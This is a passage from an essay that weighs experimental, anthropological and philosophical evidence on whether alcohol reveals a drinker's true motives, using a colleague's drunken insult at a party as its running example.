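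Other work concerns the future, which is usually less vivid than the present. *Episodic foresight is impaired following acute alcohol intoxication* (Elliott and colleagues, 2023) found that alcohol impaired people's ability to imagine future situations and act with them in mind. According to PsyPost's *Even moderate alcohol intake affects your episodic foresight*, neither the 124 participants nor the staff who tested them were supposed to know who had received alcohol. Elliott and colleagues suggest that poor foresight may be one way alcohol myopia comes about. That may well be right, but poor foresight is also consistent with the view that drinkers merely lose restraint, because it would explain why they ignore consequences. It doesn't explain why a hand stamp made them more cautious than sober people.

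Monk, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Drink and be merry?*, gave 47 students alcohol or a placebo and showed them short videos of three figures talking in front of a crowd of 200. If alcohol narrows attention, drinkers' emotions should have followed the three figures more closely than sober people's did. The researchers found no support for this. Drinkers also smiled more than sober participants at sad crowds, although sadness was the most obvious thing on the screen. Alcohol may have improved their mood directly, in which case narrowing attention is only part of what it does. But the sample was small, the figures were faceless mannequins, and viewers had no decision to make, whereas the theory makes its clearest predictions when people have reasons both for and against doing something.

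The Iowa Gambling Task, in which players gradually learn which decks of cards are worth choosing from the gains and losses they bring, adds another complication. *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning*, a 2025 paper, found that alcohol affected how people learned from rewards but not from punishments. A loss can be as prominent as a gain, so a general narrowing of attention does not by itself predict this difference. A bad mood had a similar effect, so the effect is not specific to alcohol.

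Recent research therefore supports some of the steps in the theory but does not confirm all of them. The evidence that prominent cues guide drunken decisions is stronger than the evidence about what happens to attention between drinking and deciding.

### The wider record on aggression

Tiffany Ito, Norman Miller and Vicki Pollock published a meta-analysis of 49 studies of alcohol and aggression in 1996. They examined two explanations of why drinkers respond less to reasons for holding back, one based on reduced anxiety and the other on inhibitory conflict. The level of conflict made some difference to how much more aggressive drinkers were than sober people, but neither explanation adequately accounted for the variation between studies.

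Steele and Southwick found a larger difference, with almost no effect of alcohol under low conflict and a large one under high conflict. Their meta-analysis covered many behaviors, while Ito and colleagues covered only aggression but had more studies of it. Conflict may matter more for some behaviors than for others. It is also hard to judge from a description of an experiment how torn its participants felt, and errors in such ratings would make conflict look less important than it is.

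Ito and colleagues also found that drinkers' extra aggression was smaller when participants' attention was on themselves. Alcohol myopia can explain this, because people who are thinking about themselves are more likely to remember their own standards. Frustration widened the gap in aggression between drunk and sober people, while provocation narrowed it. The effect of provocation is harder for the theory to explain, since an obvious provocation is the kind of cue that should capture a drinker's attention. One answer is that strong provocation makes sober people retaliate too, and many shock machines have a maximum setting, so drinkers have little room to go further. But supporters of the theory would have counted a wider gap as a success, so the theory can accommodate either result and gets little support from either.

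The experiments in which researchers changed a single cue are better evidence than the meta-analysis that a prominent cue can cause drinkers to behave differently, because the groups differed in little else. The 49 studies are better evidence of how much drunken aggression the theory explains, and it seems to explain some of it. The theory is less helpful in explaining why two guests who hear the same remark after the same drinks react differently, though sober traits do help predict this to some extent.

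The theory can also become impossible to disprove when it is applied to a single insult. In the gambling studies, the researchers decided beforehand which cue would be prominent and printed it in large letters. Nobody did this at the party, so friends may conclude that the teasing remark must have been the most prominent cue simply because an insult followed it. If the colleague had embraced his friend instead, they would have concluded that the toast was most prominent.

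### Whether a cue can only release what was already there

A defender of the revelation view can accept all of these results and still reply, as before, that a cue only releases an impulse the person already has. On this view, the words "AIDS Kills" would not affect someone who did not care about AIDS, and large letters would not stop a gambler who did not mind losing money.

A 2016 study that Parrott describes for ISRA supports part of this argument. Heavy-drinking men sat in a room with two large mirrors and a television that showed them live footage of themselves. Their drinks stood on a coaster that read "What does my behavior say about me?" Every man in this group had the same reminders, but they reduced drunken aggression only among men whose traits suggested they were open to self-reflection.

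People may also differ in which cues stand out to them. *The associations among personality, alcohol-related Protective Behavioural Strategies (PBS), alcohol consumption* cites the suggestion that someone's earlier view of the benefits and risks of unprotected sex may predict which stand out more after drinking. Anger can work similarly. *Alcohol Myopia Revisited*, a 2010 review, proposes hostile brooding as one mechanism linking narrowed attention to aggression. If the colleague had been brooding about his friend for weeks, his own thoughts may have been the most prominent cue at the party. The narrowing view and the revelation view would then both be right about the insult, since alcohol would have narrowed his attention to a grudge he really had.

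But the reply works only by making the revelation view much weaker. If a prominent provocation releases real hostility, then a prominent warning must release real caution, and a request for help must release real kindness. Drink would expose whichever concern the surroundings made most prominent, including the concern that normally restrains the person, and would no longer have any special tendency to expose what the person has been suppressing. Someone who saw the colleague only during the toast would have as much reason to call him affectionate underneath as someone who saw only the insult would have to call him cruel.

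The reply also confuses an impulse that existed beforehand with one that the cue creates. The men in the shock experiments could not have had a grudge against their opponent, because the opponent did not exist. The shocks made them angry. They were already disposed to get angry when shocked, but so are most people, and it would be strange to call that a hidden motive. Likewise, the teasing remark might have caused the colleague ten seconds of annoyance, which sober people usually let pass, without stirring up any older resentment.

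A better experiment could separate these possibilities by measuring sober people's feelings about a particular friend, giving some of them alcohol, and then varying whether the friend's teasing or the friendship was more prominent. If only people with an existing resentment became hostile, the revelation view would be right about where the hostility came from. If people without any resentment became hostile whenever the teasing was prominent, narrowed attention to a cue would be enough to produce hostility. The candy study by Hofmann and colleagues did the first part by measuring what people liked before they drank, and the hand-stamp study did the last part by changing what people noticed.

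The content of the insult can help the friend a little in judging whether it came from an older grievance. Narrowed attention would lead many people to respond angrily to the teasing remark. If the colleague instead ignored the remark and brought up a loan from six years ago, nothing in the room would explain why he thought of it, and the friend would have better reason to suspect that it had been bothering him all along.

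## The case that drunken conduct follows learned expectations

The anthropologist Anne Fox observed that drunk people insult their friends and start fights but seldom start picking pockets. Most people, she wrote, would not excuse a theft because the thief was drunk. The blog post *Why we drink* (2015) quotes her remarks from a survey of Australian and New Zealand drinking for the brewer Lion. Research on teenagers fits her point. *The Cultural Context of Adolescent Drinking and Violence in 30 European Countries* (Felson, Savolainen and colleagues, 2011) cites earlier work in which drinking seemed to cause some of the violence among adolescents but none of the shoplifting. Heavier drinkers did shoplift more, apparently because the same teenagers were inclined to do both.

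Neither weaker restraint nor narrowed attention readily explains why drinking should lead to fights and not to theft. Plenty of sober people could use the money in an unattended wallet, and the wallet can be as noticeable as a teasing remark. On the script view, people learn which misdeeds drinking will excuse, and commit those when drunk.

### Drunkenness as "time out"

Craig MacAndrew and Robert Edgerton made the classic case for this view in *Drunken Comportment* (1969). They accepted that alcohol makes people clumsy everywhere, but not that it removes their moral inhibitions by acting on the brain. If it did, they argued, it should do so in every society.

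One of their cases comes from the anthropologist Dwight Heath, who lived among the Camba of eastern Bolivia in the 1950s. At weekend and holiday parties, the Camba sat in a circle, toasting one another and sharing glasses of a sugar-cane spirit that was 89 percent alcohol, more than twice the strength of ordinary vodka. People passed out, woke up and began again. Heath reported no fights, hardly any sexual advances and no tearful confessions. If drink brings out hidden hostility by weakening restraint, people this drunk should have shown some.

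Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, offers better evidence against the revelation view than the Camba, who may have had little hostility to bring out. Rarotongans changed how they behaved when drunk. They once held very large parties at which men and women drank home brew together. Within a fairly short time they excluded the women, and the men drank the same brew in small groups in the bush, kept themselves under fairly good control and expelled anyone who didn't. Older islanders told the sociologist Edwin Lemert that the mixed parties had led to too much adultery and too many illegitimate children. In one village, a single man had led the change. Excluding women also removed much of the opportunity for adultery, so new expectations can't explain the whole change.

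MacAndrew and Edgerton also stressed that drunken people stay within limits even when they seem wild. In some societies drunkenness led to sexual orgies, yet the participants still observed incest taboos that covered distant relatives by blood and marriage and that outsiders found hard to understand. Drinkers who can apply such rules have not lost all control. This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because people who had lost only some of their restraint would also obey the strongest prohibitions. But the limits do vary between societies. Some Teton Sioux, for example, pretended to be drunk as an excuse for stealing, so drunkenness could excuse theft in at least some societies.

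MacAndrew and Edgerton's explanation was that many societies treat drunkenness as *time out*, a period in which the usual rules are relaxed and people are less accountable for what they do. MacAndrew restated the idea at a 1981 conference, whose proceedings Room and Collins published as *Alcohol and Disinhibition*. He described time out as an option that other people may refuse to honor. In a university cafeteria, he had overheard a woman ask a man what had got into him the night before. The man said he had been pretty smashed, but she did not accept the excuse and asked whether that was the best he could do.

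### Acting drunk without being very drunk

If drunken behavior is partly a performance, people should be able to start and stop it faster than their bodies can absorb or clear alcohol. The anthropologist Mac Marshall collected many such reports for the same conference. On the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, Sioux partygoers grew animated when someone opened a bottle, before everyone had taken a drink. Rarotongans stopped staggering when something suddenly needed their attention. Among the Chippewa of Minnesota, the researcher Joseph Westermeyer saw the same people drink with restraint in a white bar and, later that evening, become loud and unsteady in an Indian bar after one or two drinks. When Chippewa acquaintances unexpectedly met him in an Indian bar, they stopped being loud and unsteady while they talked with him.

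Children learn how to act drunk by watching others. In Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia, boys aged eight to ten sniffed empty bottles, staggered around shouting war cries and collapsed in giggles. A young Teton Sioux man recalled that after his first beers, at 14, he threw away his hat on the way home because he had seen drunks do it.

The observers seem to have judged by eye how drunk people were, and some may have mistaken real drunkenness for acting, particularly in communities where they were outsiders. A sudden emergency could also sober someone up briefly by capturing their attention, which fits the view that alcohol narrows attention. But neither narrowed attention nor lost restraint can explain why people become rowdy before drinking anything.

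Marshall also reported that Trukese men brawled when drunk in their twenties and largely stopped in their mid-thirties, though they drank as much as before. He attributed this to what the community expected of men at each age. In many places, young men also fight more than older men when sober, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Westermeyer's, in which the same people's behavior changed within a single evening.

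### What later researchers kept and questioned

Room (2001), in *Intoxication and bad behaviour*, reviewed how the theory had held up after three decades of research. He kept the central claim that drunken conduct varies between cultures, and wrote that the next task was to explain why. Feigned drunkenness turned out to be fairly widespread. It seems to be a tactic of people with less power, for whom an excuse is especially useful, such as the weaker side in dealings between two cultures or young people under their elders' authority.

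Room was more doubtful about how far drunkenness excuses bad conduct. He argued that in English-speaking societies it is an excuse, but not a very good one, and that other cultures seem to have reached similar compromises. He also questioned the common contrast between "wet" societies, where people drink moderately and often, and "dry" ones, where they drink rarely and to get drunk.

Differences between countries may also have a simpler cause than beliefs about alcohol. Felson and colleagues analyzed a survey of up to 84,070 students aged 15 and 16. They first measured the relationship between drinking and fights that the students did not blame on alcohol. Drink could not have caused those fights, so this relationship had to come from other differences between drinkers and nondrinkers. They then measured the relationship between drinking and all fights, and treated the excess as the effect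 of alcohol. This effect was large in the Nordic countries and Eastern Europe, and small or absent around the Mediterranean.

Felson and colleagues attribute this regional pattern mainly to differences in how often teenagers drank enough to get drunk, which Mediterranean teenagers seldom did, and how often they got drunk without adults around. The pattern appears to match what MacAndrew and Edgerton would have predicted, but Room and Bullock (2002), whom Felson and colleagues cite, found no support for the idea that beliefs about alcohol accounted for the regional differences. A weakness of the method is that students had to say whether drink had caused their fights. More of them may blame drink where it is a good excuse, which would inflate the apparent effect of alcohol.

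Surveys and field reports can't separate the effect of belief from that of the drug, because people who drink nearly always know it.

### Four groups of drinkers

The *balanced placebo design* extends the ordinary placebo experiment by varying what people drink independently of what they think they are drinking, which gives four groups:

| | Given alcohol | Given no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Told it is alcohol** | Drug and belief | Belief only (placebo) |
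| **Told it is not alcohol** | Drug only (antiplacebo) | Neither (control) |

The new group is the antiplacebo group. Its average minus the control average is the effect of the drug alone, and the placebo average minus the control average is the effect of belief. If these effects add up, people who knowingly drink alcohol should differ from the control group by the sum of the two. If the difference is larger, each effect strengthens the other.

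The antiplacebo group is the hardest to run because participants have to drink enough alcohol to affect them without tasting it or noticing that they are getting drunk. Bègue, Subra and colleagues (2008), in *A message in a bottle*, cite earlier experiments in which 60 or even 90 percent of participants were suspicious. Participants who realize that the experimenters lied about the drink may behave more carefully for the rest of the session. Some studies, including *Moderate acute alcohol use impairs intentional inhibition rather than stimulus-driven inhibition*, therefore omit this group, but without it researchers can't observe how alcohol affects people who don't believe they have drunk any.

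### The older experiments on aggression

Bushman and Cooper (1990), in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression*, combined 30 experiments on men who were social drinkers. Their average effect sizes, with margins of error as ranges, were:

| Comparison | What it isolates | *d* | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol vs. control | Drug and belief together | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Alcohol vs. placebo | Drug, in people who expect it | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
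| Antiplacebo vs. control | Drug alone | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 |
| Placebo vs. control | Belief alone | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |

The second row is the usual evidence that alcohol itself makes men aggressive, since both groups believed they were drinking it. The last row is evidence against a strong script view, since merely believing they had drunk alcohol had no clear effect on people. But alcohol also had no clear effect on people who did not know they had drunk it. Bushman and Cooper suggested that alcohol may cause aggression only when people both drink it and believe they have.

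If believing one has drunk alcohol adds even a little aggression, the gap between alcohol and placebo should be smaller than the gap between alcohol and control, because the placebo group shares the belief. Instead it was more than twice as large, partly because the two comparisons drew on different sets of experiments. In the experiments that included all three groups, the alcohol–placebo gap shrank to 0.26, and the placebo group was, if anything, slightly less aggressive than the control group.

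Participants given a placebo may have become suspicious when they did not feel drunk, and watched their behavior more closely. In 10 of the 13 alcohol–placebo experiments that reported a check, what participants said about their drink depended on its actual contents. Many had evidently noticed what they were drinking, so these experiments are a poor test of how believing one has drunk alcohol affects behavior.

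The experimenters' expectations also seem to have mattered. The alcohol–placebo difference was 0.76 when they knew who had received alcohol and 0.28 when they did not. The smaller difference is still distinguishable from zero, so the drug itself probably has some effect. But in the experiments where experimenters did not know, people who knowingly drank alcohol were no more aggressive than the sober control group (*d* = −0.13, range −0.38 to 0.12). That comparison is the closest to ordinary life, and it gives little support to the idea that drink reliably makes men aggressive.

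### A more convincing deception

Bègue and colleagues tried to avoid suspicion by hiding that the study was about alcohol. They recruited men in Grenoble, France, for what appeared to be a food-tasting company, with posters and hostesses, and analyzed the results of 116 of them. Each man drank three cold fruit cocktails containing no alcohol, a moderate dose (meant to produce a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent) or a high dose (0.1 percent). Independently of the real dose, the hostess told each man that he was getting no alcohol, the equivalent of two or three glasses of vodka, or the equivalent of five or six, which made nine groups. Men who unknowingly received alcohol were told that the company was developing a drink for people who like the taste of alcohol but don't want to drink it, which gave them an innocent explanation for anything they tasted.

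An actor posing as another taster provoked each man twice. Before the drinks arrived, he gave the man a look of dislike and swore. After the drinks, he put far too much salt and hot sauce in the man's mashed potatoes and kicked his chair. A second actor urged the man to take revenge. Finally, the man seasoned the first actor's mashed potatoes while alone in the room and behind a screen. He had 50 doses of hot sauce and 80 of salt in front of him.

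The more alcohol the men believed they had drunk, the more salt and hot sauce they used, but the amount they had actually drunk made no detectable difference. Only six men realized they had been deceived about the drink, and the researchers excluded them.

This is the best experimental evidence for the script view, but one shouldn't rely on it too heavily. The effect of belief only just reached statistical significance (*p* < 0.05), in an experiment from before preregistration was common. With about 13 men in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of the drug. They had predicted that the real dose would matter, and they suggested several reasons why it might not have. Some men may already have been past their peak blood alcohol level, hot sauce may be a less sensitive measure than electric shocks, and such strong provocation, with someone urging revenge, may make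 sober men retaliate as much as drunk ones.

It is also unclear how belief produced the effect. The men may have been giving themselves an excuse, although they had no audience. When a supposed manager later asked what they had done, they admitted to an average of 3.7 doses of hot sauce instead of the actual 5.9, so they apparently knew that others would disapprove. Alternatively, the idea of alcohol may bring aggression to mind. Bègue and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognized aggressive words faster after seeing alcohol-related cues, and judged someone's behavior to be more hostile after seeing alcohol advertisements. Either way, the men had learned to connect drinking with aggression, and a false statement about a cocktail was enough to trigger that connection.

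### Which effects follow the drug

In *Intoxication without anticipation*, McNeill, Monk and colleagues (2021) gave 100 people drinks in the four groups of the balanced placebo design. They used grain alcohol so that people who weren't supposed to know they were drinking alcohol would not taste it. Alcohol itself impaired *inhibitory control*, the ability to hold back a response, more than the belief that one had drunk it. Alcohol also led people to drink more afterward, but belief did not. Only belief increased *attentional bias*, the tendency of drink-related things to draw a drinker's attention. Both increased craving, though alcohol did so more strongly.

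So alcohol itself does weaken one form of restraint, contrary to the most radical version of the script view. That version still appears in the BBC opinion piece *Is the alcohol message all wrong?*, which asserts that people can get "roaring drunk" on a placebo. People given a placebo can act drunk, but their ability to stop a response suffers less than if they had drunk alcohol. Alcohol itself also seems to change how people perceive others' emotions. *Bibi ergo sum* cites two balanced placebo experiments in which alcohol had this effect and the belief that they had drunk it did not.

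Believing they have drunk alcohol can even make people more cautious, reversing the drug's effect. In *Differential effects of alcohol and alcohol expectancy on risk-taking during simulated driving*, participants chose between lanes that carried different risks of hitting a cone. Those who had received alcohol without expecting it chose risky lanes more often than sober participants, while those who knew they had received it chose them less often. Perhaps they had learned that drunk drivers should be careful, and overcorrected.

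In these experiments, basic abilities, such as stopping a response or reading a face, depend mainly on the drug. Belief has more room to influence what people do with their weakened abilities. Aggression probably depends on both, but how much on each is unresolved, because the older experiments deceived too few people and the most convincing deception has produced only one modest result. The polite colleague who insulted his friend had six drinks and knew it, so both the alcohol and his beliefs about it were influencing him.

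### Permission and motive

Even if the colleague was following a script, a defender of the revelation view has a good reply: time out frees people from blame, and what someone does when he expects no blame shows his motives. Some of the anthropological evidence supports this. Lemert told the 1981 conference that the Salish of the Northwest coast long remembered wrongs done to them and were most likely to confront the offender when drunk. Drinking gave them an occasion to air real grievances. A judge in colonial Mexico complained that people drank before planned attacks because they counted on escaping punishment.

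The reply works if a script only permits bad behavior, but many scripts also encourage it. Young Trukese men brawled to build a reputation for bravery. A young man's brawling was therefore good evidence that he wanted other people's respect, but not that he hated the man he hit. In an office where people are expected to "roast" each other after a few drinks, an insult may likewise come from someone who wants to join in.

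Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 20 of 100 colleagues have a grudge against the friend. In an office where drunken insults are shocking, 4 of those 20 might insult him at the party, along with 1 of the other 80. Four of the five insults then come from people with a grudge, so the friend has good reason to suspect one. Where drunken insults are a tradition, 12 of the 20 might insult him, along with 32 of the other 80. Only 12 of those 44 people, or 27 percent, have a grudge. That is only slightly higher than the 20 percent of all colleagues who have one, so the insult is very weak evidence of a grudge.

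The friend therefore needs to know what people in that office do when they drink, which he can't learn from the colleague's behavior. The content of the insult can again help a little. If everyone else joked about haircuts and bad parking and the colleague brought up the friend's divorce, the office tradition would not explain that choice.

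## The case that no single state shows the real person

Suppose the colleague has been polite at every lunch and rude at every office party for years. On the conditional view, the whole pattern is the truth about him, so it is a mistake to ask whether the lunches or the parties show the real man. Personality psychologists reached a similar idea after decades of looking, mostly without success, for people who behave the same way everywhere.

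### Inconsistent in consistent ways

Walter Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) describes a 1920s study in which Theodore Newcomb recorded how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, including how much each boy talked at meals. Newcomb was shocked to find that the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14. A correlation of 1 would have meant that a boy's standing in one situation perfectly predicted his standing in another, and 0 that it was no help. Later studies also found low correlations. Vranas (2009), in *Against Moral Character Evaluations*, cites one of 307 college students whose punctuality correlated at 0.19 across six situations, including breakfast and church.

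Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that some of this variation was a stable part of personality, though many psychologists had treated it as measurement error and averaged it away. Their evidence came from a six-week camp for children with behavior problems, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. They recorded how the child responded when another child teased or befriended them, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. Teasing provokes most children, so the researchers compared each child's behavior with the other children's average in the same situation. The differences formed the child's *if-then profile*. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive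 when other children were friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning.

The researchers then compared each child's profile on one set of occasions with the same child's profile on a separate set. If the profiles were only noise, the average correlation would have been zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression and 0.41 for compliance, but only 0.19 for kind or helpful talk. Each profile covered just five situations, so the correlation for any one child is imprecise, but the averages are hard to explain as noise.

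Mischel and Shoda count moods among the situations that people respond to, so it seems natural to treat drunkenness or exhaustion as another such situation. The camp study did not test this, and the claim that the colleague behaves consistently at parties is an extrapolation from it.

People also differ on average, which limits the conditional view. In Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984), 42 people reported their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent across situations, but people's average levels tended to be. Both can be true. If any two situations correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *K* situations correlate at

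*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

With Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 between situations, boys' average behavior across one set of 20 situations would correlate at 0.77 with their average across another 20, so some boys can fairly be called more outgoing than others overall. But even a perfectly measured average would correlate with behavior in one new situation at only √0.14, or 0.37.

The average is even less useful for predicting behavior in a different kind of situation. Vranas supposes that honesty correlates at 0.3 between two school situations, or between two parties, but at only 0.1 between a school situation and a party. Average honesty at school then cannot correlate with average honesty at parties above 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33, however many school situations are averaged. Likewise, the friend may learn little from ten years of lunches about how the colleague behaves at parties, or from parties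 about how the colleague behaves at lunch.

### The packed glass

A glass packed for the mail will not break when someone knocks the box, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing *masks* the glass's disposition to break. A defender of the revelation view can also use this example, and argue that restraint is like the packing, that drink removes it, and that the colleague was ready to insult his friend all along.

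According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is only disposed to break when struck without the packing. On this account, the colleague was disposed to insult his friend when teased after six drinks, and had no such disposition at lunch.

Restraint is also part of the colleague, unlike the packing around the glass, and philosophers disagree about whether anything can mask its own dispositions. Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial dispositionalism*, argues that it can. One of her examples is a berry that is still poisonous even though its indigestible skin lets people swallow it whole without harm. According to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, Choi rejects all such internal safeguards because he sees no clear difference between the plausible cases and the absurd ones.

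The berry is a good model of someone with a settled resentment that he never voices. But dispositions can also come and go. As David Lewis pointed out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), annoyances can make a man irascible, and peace and quiet can soothe him again. If drink works like the annoyances, the colleague's readiness to insult his friend began at the party, and his good manners weren't hiding it that morning. The insult looks the same whether the drink revealed this readiness or created it.

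Which case it was matters more for explaining the insult than for planning for next week. *On Dispositional Masks* distinguishes using a disposition to explain what happened from using it to predict what would happen. For prediction, the mask matters as much as the disposition it covers. A fragile glass will survive the mail if it is well packed, and a colleague whose restraint never fails at lunch will be pleasant there.

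### Whether every state counts equally

If none of a person's countless dispositions is more real than the rest, every act seems to reveal him equally. A man who hits his wife only when drunk could correctly point out that he is gentle in most conditions.

But dispositions that are equally real can differ greatly in importance. Some matter because the conditions that trigger them are common. A father who is harsh whenever he is tired will be harsh most evenings. Others matter because the stakes are high when they appear. A lifeguard may face only one real emergency in her career, but a swimmer could drown if she panics, however calm she is the rest of the time.

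Manley and Wasserman's theory of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, allows such weighting. On this theory, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which something strikes it, and context helps determine what proportion is suitable. Nobody has a good way to count those cases, since there are infinitely many.

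Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, argues that the seriousness of what someone does matters more than how ordinary the situation is. He asked 32 psychology students to imagine learning that their best friend would refuse them easy help, without a sufficient excuse, in some very unlikely situation such as a flood. Twenty-six said this was relevant to the friend's character. He also imagines a man who stays out of bars because he knows he would get into fights and start shooting people. Vranas would not call him good, even if he never hurts anyone. But staying out of bars is also a disposition, and Vranas grants that it makes the man better than an equally dangerous man who doesn't avoid them.

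Vranas thinks most people would behave terribly in many situations and admirably in many others. In one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of 40 participants went up to the highest setting on a fake shock machine, despite the screams of a man in the next room. In a staged theft on a beach, all 10 people who had agreed to watch a stranger's things stopped the thief, but only 4 of 36 did so when the stranger had merely asked them for a light. Vranas would replace judgments of a person's whole character with narrower ones, such as "regularly nice to his colleagues". He draws a broad conclusion from a handful of experiments, and *Errors about errors* (Sreenivasan 2002) had already objected to similar arguments on the grounds that such situations are inadequate tests of character. The beach result is still striking, because one short request greatly changed how likely people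 were to intervene.

### When an altered state is good evidence

Before the Stanford prison experiment, some undergraduates ran their own mock prison for a weekend. Some who had played prisoners ended long friendships with guards, believing that the role had revealed the guards' "true" selves. But the prisoners had not seen each other act as guards. If most of them would have been just as cruel, the cruelty barely distinguished the guards from anyone else.

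*Bayes' rule* makes this reasoning exact. Let *G* mean that the colleague has a grudge and *I* that he insults his friend. The probability of a grudge, given the insult, is

P(*G* | *I*) = P(*I* | *G*) P(*G*) / [P(*I* | *G*) P(*G*) + P(*I* | not *G*) P(not *G*)]

Here P(*G*) is the probability of a grudge before the insult, and P(*I* | *G*) is the probability that someone with a grudge delivers an insult. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 colleagues, or 20 percent, have a grudge. All the rates below are invented.

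| Situation | Insults from the 200 with a grudge | Insults from the 800 without | Probability of a grudge after an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk | 60 (30%) | 80 (10%) | 43% |
| Sober | 10 (5%) | 4 (0.5%) | 71% |
| Sober, and the friend is the boss | 1 (0.5%) | 4 (0.5%) | 20% |

In the first two rows, the sober insult is much better evidence of a grudge than the drunken one. A sober insult is ten times as likely from someone with a grudge as from someone without, but a drunken insult is only three times as likely. The ratio falls because people with a grudge are six times as likely to insult the friend when drunk as when sober, while people without one are twenty times as likely.

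The third row represents an office where the friend can fire people. Everyone with a grudge now has a strong reason to hide it when sober, and the few sober insults come from tactless people, who are equally common among those with and without a grudge. A sober insult therefore leaves the probability of a grudge unchanged at 20 percent. If the drunken rates stay the same, a drunken insult is now better evidence, raising the probability to 43 percent. If only 2 percent of people without a grudge insulted the boss when drunk, they would deliver 16 insults, compared with 60 from people with a grudge. A drunken insult would then raise the probability to 79 percent, and Plato's wine test would work well in that office.

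The absence of an insult is also evidence. With the original rates, a drunken evening without an insult lowers the probability of a grudge from 20 to 16 percent, while a sober evening without one lowers it only to 19 percent, because sober insults are so rare.

A second drunken insult would raise the probability of a grudge to 69 percent if nothing but a possible grudge linked it to the first. But if the colleague is simply rude at parties, the second insult was likely with or without a grudge and adds almost no evidence. Stable if-then profiles make this a serious possibility. The friend would learn more from seeing the colleague in a different condition than at another party.

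### Four tests

The four views make different predictions about what happens when researchers, or friends, vary the conditions.

| Test | Revelation view | Narrowing view | Script view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reversal:** does the behavior flip when the cues flip? | No, the same motive keeps showing | Yes, and more than in the ordinary state | Only if the new cues change what people expect or excuse | It may, in a pattern particular to the person |
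| **Convergence:** do different impairments produce the same behavior? | Yes, in the same person | Yes, if the same cues are prominent | No, unless the impairments share a script | Not in general |
| **Prediction:** does the behavior forecast ordinary conduct? | Yes, where ordinary restraint is weak | Only where the same cues dominate | Only where the same script applies | Mostly forecasts the same state recurring |
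| **Competence:** do unrelated skills fail too? | Not necessarily, since only restraint has to fail | Yes, if they require attention to several things | Not from belief alone | Depends on the condition |

The hand-stamp experiment tested whether drinkers' intentions would reverse, and they did. The test is fair only if someone defending the view that such states reveal true motives specifies the hidden motive beforehand.

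Testing for convergence requires observing the same people in each condition. If the colleague is cruel to his friend when drunk, when exhausted after a night flight and when frightened, his cruelty probably does not depend on learned expectations about how people behave at parties. But each impairment may have narrowed his attention to the same irritating remark, so the test is most informative when the cues differ between conditions.

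A failed prediction doesn't settle whether a motive is real, because strong restraint can keep a real motive out of ordinary conduct for years. The best places to look for the motive are where ordinary restraint is weak, such as anonymous reviews or messages that the colleague thought his friend would never see. A successful prediction also has to be better than one based on what observers already knew about the person.

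The competence test is whether the colleague could still follow the conversation and split the bill. If he couldn't, drink had impaired more than his restraint, and the insult may have been a joke he was too drunk to tell properly. He could still have held a grudge, but his impairment is another possible explanation for the insult, so the friend should be less sure that resentment was behind it.

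The conditional view is the hardest to disprove with these tests because it allows people to differ in almost any way. It can still fail if someone behaves inconsistently under the same conditions. If the colleague has the same drinks in the same company at three parties, and is rude at the first, charming at the second and silent at the third, then even "rude when drunk" is a false description of him.

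## Whether drink makes people easier to read

If drink shows what people are really like, strangers who watch them drinking should judge their personalities more accurately than strangers who watch them sober. What people say they want after a few drinks should also predict what they do once they are sober. Psychologists have applied the prediction test to alcohol in both ways.

### Better impressions, but not more accurate ones

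In *Self-Expression While Drinking Alcohol*, Orehek, Human and colleagues (2020) asked whether alcohol makes first impressions more positive, more accurate, or both. They randomly assigned 720 people to drink a vodka and cranberry cocktail, a placebo or a nonalcoholic control drink while talking in small groups. Strangers then rated the participants' personalities from short clips.

Psychologists call such clips thin slices. *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions* found that accuracy depended on what observers were judging and rose with the length of the clip, with 60-second clips giving the best accuracy for their length. So the strangers could learn something from the clips, and alcohol could have made it easier to see.

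To separate accuracy from positivity, researchers need an independent measure of each person's traits, usually a questionnaire that the person or a friend has filled in. Suppose three guests score 2, 4 and 6 for warmth on such a questionnaire, and strangers who see them sober rate them 3, 4 and 5. These ratings lie on a straight line:

rating = *a* + *b* × (questionnaire score)

Here *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5. The average rating measures positivity. The slope *b* measures accuracy, or how much of the real difference between two guests appears in the strangers' ratings. If drink made everyone seem a point warmer, the ratings would be 4, 5 and 6, but *b* would still be 0.5, so the strangers would be no better at telling the warm guest from the cold one. If drink revealed people, the ratings would move toward 2, 4 and 6. The average would stay at 4 while *b* rose toward 1, and the coldest guest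 would make a worse impression than he did sober.

In KMJ's *Indulgence Impacts Personality Perception*, strangers formed a better impression of drinkers, rating them as more extraverted and less neurotic (less prone to worry and low moods), but overall judged them no more accurately than the other participants. The one significant difference in accuracy goes against the revelation view, since strangers judged extraversion less accurately in drinkers than in people who drank the placebo. Alcohol may have made quiet people talkative enough to resemble outgoing ones, or the difference may be due to chance. Five traits and two comparison drinks allow ten comparisons, and ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40 percent of the time.

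KMJ's columnist concludes that the experiment disproves the idea that alcohol reveals the true self. That goes too far, but the study's size is not the problem. With about 240 people per drink, the margin of error on a difference between two averages is roughly 0.18 standard deviations, or somewhat more because people in the same conversation influence one another. The experiment could have missed a slight gain in accuracy, but probably not one as large as the proverb implies.

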